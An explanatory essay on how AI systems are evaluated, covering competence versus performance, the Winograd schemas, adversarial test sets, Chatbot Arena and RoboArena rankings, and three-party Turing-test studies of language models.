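Even a recent failure that testers can reproduce may not show that a system lacks the ability being tested. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines usually neglect this distinction, and he used research on babies and animals as his model.

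Babies seem to know something about gravity, even though they drop their favourite toys. When psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop toys because they can't yet control their hands. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he had failed even without needing to speak, there was better reason to think that he, unlike the babies, lacked the underlying ability.

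Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, which avoids arguments about whether a machine knows anything. They think researchers readily doubt that a good score shows real ability but seldom doubt that a bad score shows a lack of it. They call this trust in bad scores "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks other features of a test that could have caused the failure.

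In one case, language models did poorly because of the prompt. In "The keys that the guard by the doors carries are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though "guard" and "doors" are closer. An earlier study had found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation, so the comparison had partly measured who knew what the task was. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

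An answer format can also hide a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can follow a story about someone with a false belief. A model without chat training may be unable to reply in the required form, yet the probabilities it gives to the possible endings may still reveal the ability. A short limit on reasoning may hide an ability too. Millière and Rathkopf note that the same model can fail a problem and then solve it when allowed more text to reason in, so a report of a failure should also state that limit.

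Firestone's example of a failure with no such excuse involves image classifiers. Researchers trained nine neural networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but remained at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. Firestone went through the usual excuses. Limits of human eyesight couldn't explain the gap, since people did better than the networks. Nor could a restricted set of answers, because people and networks had the same two to choose from. He concluded that the difference was probably a deep one. (Bowman's rule applies here too. These were image classifiers from before 2020, and their trouble with matching shapes is no guide to what present systems can see.)

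Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a failure on a test can be excused. In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver must work out what MNO becomes. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, and the scores fell, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool, and that counting is a separate skill. Both sides accept that the scores fell, but they disagree about whether somebody who understands the analogy but loses count has failed at analogy. They can't use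 scores to settle that until they agree on what the test is for.

Someone determined to defend a chatbot can blame any failure on the prompt, so a tester has to be able to check that explanation. Lampinen's explanation is convincing because he changed the prompt and the failure disappeared. Human scores need checking too, since people also make mistakes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls neglecting this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as judging machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

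For many purposes, it does not matter whether a system has an ability it fails to show. A customer whose chatbot gives the wrong dose for a child gains nothing from learning that a better prompt would have produced the right one. The difference between lacking an ability and failing to show it matters to people who want to repair the system or predict what it will do under other conditions, and they need controlled tests more than anyone else.

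### The Winograd schemas

Dennett used Terry Winograd's sentence about the parade permit to show how much knowledge a conversation requires. The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought such sentences could test for that knowledge without a conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a fixed set of them as an alternative to the Turing test.

Critics of free conversation as a test say it forces a machine to lie about itself, for example when someone asks how tall it is. They also say people are so forgiving about what counts as a sensible reply that a program can get by on jokes, quotations and changes of subject. The questioner can only counter this by continuing the conversation, and two people who read the same transcript may still disagree about whether the machine passed.

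A Winograd schema leaves a program no room for evasion. In the best-known example, a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the program must say which of the two objects is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearer noun, or always the first one, will be right about half the time. Levesque and colleagues believed that this design made the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much, as long as the answers weren't already online.

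Good schemas were hard to write. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is a poor test because a program can resolve "they" just from the fact that pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a race car zooming past a school bus because it was "going so fast" had a similar flaw, since people often write about race cars and speed together. The designers replaced the race car with a delivery truck. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, produced about three schemas an hour. The standard set contains 273 sentences.

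Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which recounts other researchers' doubts about the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow problem without advancing the understanding of language. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought that a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve it.

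At first the test seemed hard for machines to pass. Six systems entered a competition in 2016, and the best got 58 percent on a preliminary round of sixty pronoun problems. Large language models later did much better. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 percent on the standard set, and by November another team had reached 90.1 percent, compared with around 95 percent for people.

Researchers who went back over the 273 sentences found that word associations give away the answer in 37 of them. One sentence describes a tree that has crashed through a roof and asks what the speaker now has to get repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. These items alone can't account for the defeat, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the others would score only about 57 percent. Another group, led by Yanai Elazar, also blamed lenient scoring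 and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data, and found that scores dropped significantly once they corrected for such problems.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but had failed as a test of common sense. They gave many examples of AI systems, all from 2022 or earlier, that still lacked common sense. Their criticism of the test doesn't depend on those examples. The designers had no solid argument for assuming that a machine would need common sense to work out the pronouns. They assumed it because people seem to use common sense for that.

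Supporters of free examination think Hofstadter's warning came true, because builders prepared for a known type of question, much as Great Falls could prepare for Dennett's list of attractions. Kocijan and colleagues partly support them. They suggest setting larger tasks with free-form answers, or having someone probe a system's understanding interactively, though the results would be harder to mark.

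Supporters of fixed tests can point out that it is well known when programs beat the schemas and by how much. Because later teams used the same sentences, others could check them one by one and find the flaws. The remedies are also specific. Test makers can cover more subjects, keep some questions secret (Davis had sixty more that he never published), and give credit only when a system gets both versions of a pair right. Under the last rule, a program that always picks the nearer noun scores zero instead of 50 percent.

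The defeat of the schemas doesn't vindicate free conversation as a test either. Levesque's belief that only a machine with common sense could do well on the schemas resembles Dennett's quick-probe assumption, since both infer a wide ability from success at one activity. Kocijan and colleagues list the Turing test alongside their own as a proxy far removed from what it is meant to measure.

### Repeating the wrong questions

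The main reply to the case for fixed tests is that repeatability is of little use if the tasks are badly chosen, because more trials only reduce the effect of chance. If a bathroom scale reads five kilos light, weighing yourself on it a hundred times won't reveal the error.

No number of extra runs with the objects in their usual places would have shown how badly CogACT2 does when the objects are moved. The Winograd collection had similar gaps. Kocijan and colleagues note that it had only one schema about what people know of each other's beliefs, nothing on ethical choices and almost nothing on crafts such as knitting. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether a system could handle these subjects.

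Defenders answer that others can find and correct errors in a fixed test, as happened in both of these cases. But, as with the ruler, someone first had to suspect that the soup can's position mattered, and the benchmark's scores gave no reason to suspect it. Critics say that such suspicions usually come from people who have been trying things out.

Statistical reasoning gives the critics some support. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that when researchers claim a robot hand can handle unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects they tested matters, not the number of attempts with each. Two hundred attempts with the same mug give a precise estimate of how well the robot picks up that mug, but not other objects.

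## The case for pooling many people's free probes

A single laboratory team soon runs out of ideas for different objects a robot hand could pick up, so supporters of pooling would have many people suggest tests. Each tester decides what to ask a chatbot or have a robot do, while the organisers fix the procedure, assign the systems, keep every verdict and combine the verdicts with an agreed statistical method.

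The procedure deals with two complaints about free questioning. In a blind comparison, testers do not know which systems they are judging, so someone who dislikes a company cannot save their hardest questions for its chatbot. The organisers also record every session, so readers can find out how many attempts were made for each failure. The ranking still depends on what testers choose to ask, so if most of them enjoy riddles, it will mostly reflect skill at riddles.

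### Writing questions until a model fails

One early form of pooling asked people to beat a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) used it to build *Adversarial NLI*, a collection of problems in natural language inference. In these problems, a system reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage proves the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers collected them in a loop:

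1. A paid writer receives a passage and a target answer, such as "proves".
2. The writer composes a statement for which that answer is right but which they expect the model to misjudge.
3. The model answers at once. If it is right, the writer tries again with a new statement.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer really is the right one. Failures that they confirm go into the test set.
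5. The researchers train a stronger model, partly on the failures, and start a new round against it.

Suppose the passage reads "The museum closed at five, an hour after Mara arrived". A writer who suspects the model is bad at arithmetic might try the statement "Mara got there at four". If the model labels the statement as impossible to determine from the passage, the writer has found a failure. If the model gets it right, the writer can try harder arithmetic or a different kind of trick.

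The researchers ran three rounds against versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are now long out of date. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) moved the loop to a public website, with tasks such as answering questions about a passage and recognising hate speech. In both projects, the writer could see each answer and change tactics, which fixed tests don't allow.

Collections like these are good for finding faults, but they can rank models unfairly. Bowman points out that a patient tester can build a set on which any imperfect model scores zero. Another model's score on that set then depends on how many of the first model's mistakes it shares. Suppose models A and B each answer 90 percent of ordinary questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If writers keep only the questions that A gets wrong, A scores zero and B scores 90 percent, although the two are equally good.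 If B is instead closely related to A and shares half its mistakes, B scores 50 percent.

Bowman and George Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, added that this kind of selection removes from the test whatever the attacked model already does well. A later model could lose one of those abilities without its score falling.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the unfairness by using each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of existing tests. A stronger filter left a harder test, but the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. The remaining questions also included unusually many on which people had disagreed about the right answer. In smaller experiments with *Adversarial NLI* and a similar set, the attacked model's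 score fell more than the others' did.

Supporters can reply that Nie and colleagues, who invented the loop, never wanted a permanent ranking. They proposed a test that would keep changing, with new rounds of writing as models caught up. Organisers can also have writers attack several models, or count every attempt and report the share that fooled each model, so that twenty failures in a hundred attempts look worse than twenty in a thousand. But that share still depends on how hard the writers tried and how well they knew the model. It is simpler to give two systems the same question, without choosing it to beat either.

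### Votes between two chatbots

Chatbot Arena pools many people's free probes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it to the public in 2023, described it in a 2024 paper (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) and later renamed it LMArena. Visitors compare replies from two chatbots, vote for the better one or for a tie, and learn which chatbots they were only after voting. Because each vote covers just two chatbots and visitors ask different things, the organisers need a way to combine the votes into one ranking.

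They use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a single number for its ability, written θ. The probability that voters prefer system A to system B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two abilities, and it is one half when there is no gap. If voters prefer A 70 percent of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

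The model also predicts the results of contests that never took place. Suppose voters prefer A to B, and B to C, 70 percent of the time each. The gaps add up to about 1.69, so voters should prefer A to C about 84 percent of the time. This works only if one number is enough to describe each system. If C is weak in general but excellent at whatever A does badly, the prediction may be badly wrong.

A computer estimates the abilities by starting with every system equal and comparing the formula's predictions with the votes. It raises the ability of any system that won more often than predicted, lowers the ability of any that won less often, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Leaderboards usually multiply the results by about 174 and add a constant, which gives numbers like the Elo ratings of chess players. On that scale, a system preferred to another 70 percent of the time is rated about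 147 points higher.

A few votes leave a lot of uncertainty. If A wins 70 of 100 votes, the 95 percent interval for the true preference runs from about 61 to 79 percent, which corresponds to a gap in ability of about 0.45 to 1.3. If A wins 700 of 1,000, the interval for the gap narrows to about 0.72 to 0.99.

Visitors often ask questions whose answers they can't check, so more votes can show which reply people prefer without showing which is correct. In August 2024 the organisers reported that voters favoured long replies with plenty of formatting. They added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a chatbot gets less credit for votes its style would have won anyway. Several models changed places as a result, with GPT-4o mini falling and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising. The organisers can still correct only for features they have thought to measure, and nobody has a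 simple count of how confident or flattering a reply sounds.

### What blind voting doesn't prevent

Blind voting doesn't stop developers from choosing which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena contests and found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

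Choosing the best of many scores inflates the winner's score even if all the versions are equally good. The best of 27 is on average about two standard errors too high, so if each score has a standard error of 10 points, the winner looks about 20 points better than it is. New votes after release would gradually remove that lead, but not an advantage gained by using the 27 private trials to learn which style voters like.

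Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30 percent between them. Developers can learn from this data what visitors tend to ask. In one experiment, adding it to a model's training roughly doubled the model's win rate on a test made of questions from the Arena.

The organisers disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. They said that any developer could test models before release, and that submitting more versions than a rival was not unfair to that rival. They were more critical of Meta, which had advertised a high rank for an experimental version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. The released version ranked far lower, and the organisers said they would tighten their rules.

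Chatbot Arena's reputation has suffered, but roboticists still want something like it. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a former Meta researcher wrote that the Arena "is/was" widely accepted and complained that robotics still had no equivalent, although people had already tried to build one.

### RoboArena

Fixed tests are especially awkward for robots because a physical scene, such as a kitchen, can't be copied exactly in every laboratory. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. The evaluators tested seven vision-language-action models on the same kind of robot, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table.

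In each session, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranges some objects in front of the arm and types an instruction, such as "Pull the marker out of the tube". The first policy runs until it finishes or time runs out. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second. Afterward, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which they preferred, and explains why. The next session can take place in another room with other objects, because only the two runs within a session have to match.

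The sessions revealed behaviour that few benchmark designers would think to test. The best policy, π0-FAST-DROID, was generally good at picking up and moving ordinary objects. It also correctly interpreted an evaluator's typo, "non-read", as "non-red". But it moved when told to do absolutely nothing. Atreya and colleagues used a language model to compile these observations from the evaluators' notes.

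To check whether 612 such comparisons gave the right ranking, they built a reference ranking. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 runs. They then ranked the policies by average progress score. The rival method was a conventional protocol from earlier work, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy.

| Method | Correlation with the reference | Average worst misordering |
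|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixed protocol | 0.69 | 13% |
| Free comparisons, Elo updates one at a time | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Free comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Free comparisons, adjusted for task difficulty | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| Free comparisons, average progress scores | 0.98 | 1.1% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a method's scores rose exactly in step with the reference scores. The last column gives the average ranking error across policies. A policy's error is the largest gap in reference score between it and any policy that the method ranked in the wrong order relative to it.

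The adjustment for difficulty helps because some tasks separate policies poorly. If A would succeed at a task 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, A alone succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of sessions and B alone in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so 52 percent of sessions have a single success. If the task is so easy that they succeed 95 and 90 percent of the time, only 14 percent of sessions have a single success, and the rest give little evidence about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues' model uses the votes to sort sessions into groups by difficulty, and it allows each policy to be better at some groups than at others.

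About 100 comparisons, or 200 runs, were enough for the free method to give a good ranking, whereas the conventional protocol used 308 runs (44 × 7). The free method's advantage therefore did not come merely from using more data.

### A reference built from the same tasks

However, the reference favours the free method because it consists of the same freely chosen tasks, and 1,224 of its 4,284 runs are the ones the evaluators compared. It tests the free comparisons against a fuller set of scores on tasks they already included, but tests the conventional protocol's predictions on tasks it never covered. Using the 17 fixed tasks as the reference would have favoured the conventional protocol. A neutral reference would need a third set of tasks, such as chores that robot owners ask for.

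Atreya and colleagues reasonably answer that these policies are supposed to handle almost anything. Hundreds of instructions in dozens of scenes come closer to that aim than 17 tasks do. But the people who came up with those instructions mostly work in robotics laboratories, and their idea of a varied set of tasks may differ from a family's.

Seven policies are also too few for a precise correlation. By the standard formula, the 95 percent interval for the conventional protocol's 0.69 runs from about −0.13 to 0.95 and overlaps the interval for 0.98, which starts at 0.87. The correlations are even less informative because one policy, PG-Bin, is so weak that almost any test would rank it last and so get a respectable correlation.

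*AnyRank* (2026), which reused the RoboArena data, found that twenty separate evaluations per policy correlated well with real progress across all seven policies, but did not give a strong ranking of the six that remained when the worst was excluded. RoboArena's hundred comparisons come to only about 29 runs per policy, so a "good" ranking at that point may place the worst policy correctly and still leave the order of the middle policies uncertain.

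Fixed tests sometimes agree with free ones. *MESA* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, ranks methods in broadly the same order as RoboArena, differing mainly on which of two middling methods is better. This evidence is only indirect, because the policies were retrained on simulated demonstrations. Policies trained on real robots succeeded too rarely to be ranked reliably. NVIDIA also reports a strong correlation between RoboArena's ratings and results on its own simulated benchmark, RoboLab. The poor result of one 17-task protocol is therefore weak evidence against fixed tests in general.

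### The RoboArena leaderboard in 2026

RoboArena is now open to outside teams. A team earns a credit for each comparison it runs and can spend that credit on a comparison involving its own policy. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) reports that the project had recorded 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs by 17 July 2026.

The top of the leaderboard changed within days in early June. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported 1,924 points for Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763. On the usual Elo scale, a 43-point lead means that evaluators would prefer Spirit's policy in about 56 percent of comparisons. They would need roughly 250 direct comparisons to distinguish that rate from chance at the 95 percent confidence level.

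*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena marked Spirit's policy as low-sample, meaning the site did not yet have enough data to rank it confidently. It also reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. This can distort the results in the same way as selective reporting if people are more likely to abandon a session when their favourite is losing.

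The June ranking is probably out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks policies on a different index, and nine of its top ten in late November had been released in the previous three months. The top two were general-purpose language models.

### Free and fixed tests side by side

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger free test alongside a fixed one. They hired up to 30 full-time operators instead of relying on volunteers, and sent robots to places such as libraries, food courts and factories. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites. In the fixed test, each policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then had 25 attempts at it.

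Five policies took part in both tracks on three kinds of robot. The two tracks agreed on the order of only four, three and six of the ten pairs of policies, depending on the robot. Two random rankings would agree on five on average. On the Franka arm, the kind of robot used in RoboArena, the policy π0.5 came last of the five in the free track and first in the fixed one.

The results from both tracks may be right, because the test conditions differed. The policies had trained on each task in the fixed track, but not specifically on the requests in the free track. The tracks also used different versions of the policies and different scoring methods. To isolate the effect of letting people choose the tasks, somebody would have to run the same trained policies through both kinds of test.

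*RoboColosseum* also estimates that a pooled ranking needs more data than RoboArena's figure of 100 suggests, though that figure rests on a different measure and a single kind of robot. Random subsets of the free comparisons needed about 1,100 comparisons to put 90 percent of pairs of systems in the same order as the full data, and about 4,750 to reach 95 percent. Nguyen and colleagues also divided the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The halves agreed on about 85 percent of pairs for the Franka arm and for a two-armed robot. For the cheap SO-101 arm they agreed on 59 percent, not much better than chance, so that ranking depended heavily on which sites took part.

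Organisers need fewer comparisons if they choose the pairs more carefully. A rule from Chatbot Arena favours the pairs for which one more comparison would most reduce the uncertainty. If a pair has n comparisons and its results have standard deviation s, another comparison lowers the standard error from s/√n to s/√(n + 1). For the same s, this reduction is about thirty times as large after 10 comparisons as after 100, so the rule is about thirty times as likely to pick the less tested pair. In *RoboColosseum*, the rule cut the number of comparisons needed for 90 percent agreement from about 1,000 to between 400 and 500.

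### What pooling loses

Even a stable ranking shows only which system people preferred. In 11 percent of RoboArena's comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, often because the scores were equal. In one session, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one was diverted halfway by some plastic food, so the evaluator sensibly preferred the other. That preference captures a difference that a success rate would miss, but it doesn't show that neither policy finished the task, which matters to anyone who needs the drawer shut.

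A system can also rank high and still perform very poorly. In *RoboColosseum*'s free track, MolmoAct2 did best of the five specialised robot policies in all six task categories, yet it completed only 6 to 13 percent of the tasks in each. The Bradley-Terry model estimates only relative ability, because adding the same amount to every system's ability leaves all the predictions unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had to record successes separately.

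Pooled tests are also bad at finding causes. If a policy does worse in Montreal than in Austin, the lighting, the objects, the tasks and the evaluators' standards may all differ. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators' freedom makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and recommend smaller controlled tests for that purpose. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) combines the two approaches by having people compare recorded runs from a simulator, where a program can change the textures or move the objects. This makes it possible to isolate single causes, but the testers no longer handle a real robot.

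Blind assignment also makes it hard for evaluators to follow up on a fault. An evaluator might notice that a policy puts a cup in the right place but never lets go of it, a fault that π0-FAST-DROID showed. The evaluator would then want to try the same policy with a spoon, a sponge and a heavier cup. But the server picks two policies at random for the next session, and the evaluator can't tell whether either is the one that wouldn't let go.

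## Whether a few minutes of conversation still expose a chatbot

An interrogator in a Turing test can ask follow-up questions about anything odd in the hidden party's last reply, which RoboArena's evaluators can't do. For about fifty years after Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966, interrogators could usually identify a program this way within minutes. With language models they often can't, and the results vary a great deal with the model, its instructions and the interrogators.

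### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test, but later programmers borrowed its tricks. Many of them entered the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019 for the program that judges found most humanlike. The early rules made programs harder to expose, because entrants chose a single topic and judges had time for only a few questions. The first winner, PC Therapist, talked about "whimsical conversation", a topic on which a nonsensical reply didn't reveal that it was a program, and five of the ten judges took it for a person.

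From 1995 judges could ask about anything. In 2008 the best program, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges who each questioned it for five minutes. The sponsor's screening questions for the 2007 entries included "What is a hammer for?" and "Which is faster, a train or a plane?", and a program could enter without answering them sensibly. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, note that many of these chatbots relied on scripted replies and often failed on open-ended or ambiguous questions.

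In June 2014, at a contest at the Royal Society in London, 33 percent of the judges took a program called Eugene Goostman for a person after five minutes of conversation. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed the Turing test, treating Turing's prediction about the year 2000 as a pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, which gave judges an excuse for its bad English and ignorance. *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), a Harvard blog post, replied that anyone even slightly familiar with chatbots could have quickly recognised it as one.

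The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, needed only a few questions. He asked which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, and the program replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. It put the number of a camel's legs at "something between 2 and 4", and when he asked about an ant two questions later, it gave the same answer almost word for word. A bored teenager might dodge one question, but the repetition pointed to a stored line, and Aaronson found it only because he kept asking about legs. (He had the advantage of knowing that he was talking to a program, which the judges had to work out.)

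In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson recalled asking people in 2014 why nobody had tried to build a much better chatbot by training a neural network. Developers have since built such chatbots, and a question about a shoebox no longer exposes them.

### Three-party tests of language models

The claim that language models pass the Turing test rests mainly on experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego. They first reported the experiments in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added longer games.

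The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system. The interrogator had five minutes to question both before saying which was the human. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

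The test is stricter when the interrogator talks to two hidden parties, one human and one machine. An interrogator who talks to only one may call nearly everyone human, so a program can score well without being convincing. With one of each in every game, interrogators who can't tell them apart will be right half the time.

Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a persona prompt, which told them to answer as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Models without it received only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers chose this persona because it had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. They then ran new games with it, so the choice didn't inflate the final scores the way publishing the best of many leaderboard entries does.

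The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI system as the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
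| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators in the five-minute games picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time with the persona and 36 percent without it. They picked ELIZA 23 percent of the time.

Rahimov and colleagues object that a machine should never score above 50 percent, because it can't be more human than a human, and they take any higher score as a sign of a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen answer that the test measures how well the machine and the person each fit the interrogator's idea of a person, and some people fit it badly. They add that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too. But a score of 73 percent means that the interrogators could perceive some difference between the model and the people, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5's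 persona would have been right 73 percent of the time.

Careless interrogators can't explain why GPT-4.5's persona scored 73 percent, because guessing pulls every score towards 50 percent. The same critics suggest that many interrogators may not have been paying attention, since almost a quarter chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a person. If some interrogators guessed at random and all the others spotted ELIZA, 46 percent of verdicts would have to be guesses to produce its score of 23 percent, because guessers pick it half the time. If the same share guessed in the games against GPT-4.5's persona, the attentive interrogators must have chosen it about 93 percent of the time to bring its total to 73 percent. Not every vote for ELIZA was careless, either, as some interrogators wrote that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

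### Which questions worked

Most interrogators made conversation. In 61 percent of the games they made small talk, such as asking about a person's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 percent they asked outright whether the other party was human. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, a category that includes trick questions.

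Verdicts were most accurate when people typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried to get the model to drop its instructions, but few people did either. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Training data contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily produce another.

Jones and Bergen are cautious about inferring cause, because interrogators chose their own questions and the people who think of typing nonsense may be better judges whatever they type. The students were more accurate than the Prolific participants with all but one of the strategies, which suggests that accuracy depends on the questioner as well as the question. The students could also ask about things they shared, such as places to have lunch on campus. Randomly assigning strategies to interrogators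 would separate the effect of the strategy from that of the interrogator.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finns to catch ChatGPT 5.2 more often than Americans had caught earlier models, because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of their 36 judges sent written questions to a person and to the model, compared the answers, and gave a reason for their verdict. Of the judges, 17 identified the model correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

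The researchers sorted the judges' 178 verdicts on single questions by the kind of evidence each relied on. They scored each kind by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so 1 means always right, 0 is no better than guessing and −1 means always wrong.

| Evidence the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, tastes, feelings and other signs of a personal life | 73 | 0.14 |
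| Slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half the judges began with language, which misled them more than any other evidence. One asked what advice each respondent would give to their ten-year-old self, and based the verdict on a missing comma and a colloquial word form. The model could easily produce such details, while the human participants sometimes wrote more formally. Judges who used their knowledge of language models did best, although 24 verdicts are too few to rule out luck. This is consistent with the American result for attempts to get round the instructions.

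### A test in which almost everyone was right

In a paper revised in August 2026, Temtsin and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result from a three-party test. They set no time limit, and their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to question a person and GPT-4-Turbo. Of the 37 interrogators, 36 identified the machine. The sample is small, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for that accuracy, about 86 to 99.9 percent, is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

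The age of the model and the lack of a good persona probably account for most of the contrast between 97 percent accuracy against GPT-4-Turbo and 27 percent against GPT-4.5 with a persona. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, while GPT-4.5 is newer and had instructions chosen for this very task. The persona alone changed GPT-4.5's score by 37 points. The closest match to GPT-4-Turbo in Jones and Bergen's study is GPT-4o without a persona, which interrogators caught in 98 of 125 games, or 78 percent. Rahimov and colleagues describe another small experiment, by Restrepo, in which nine of ten interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 after about seven minutes on WhatsApp. The gap left to explain is therefore between 78 and 97 percent.

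The setting may explain much of the rest. Rahimov and colleagues tested the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. In the simple version, people from the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk chatted with one hidden party for two minutes for a fixed fee. In the enhanced version, they had five minutes and two hidden parties, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus if they identified the machine. The human they questioned earned the same bonus. Accuracy rose from 44 to 71 percent when the model had a persona and from 68 to 93 percent when it didn't.

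This experiment overstates the effect of better conditions, because everyone in the simple version was talking to the model. Its accuracy figure is therefore the share of people who answered "AI", and someone who always answered "human" would score zero. In the enhanced version, the same person would have to choose and would be right half the time. The researchers also changed the time, the pay and the layout together, so the results don't show which of them helped. Still, five minutes was enough for motivated interrogators to identify a weak model 93 percent of the time, which is close to what Temtsin and colleagues found.

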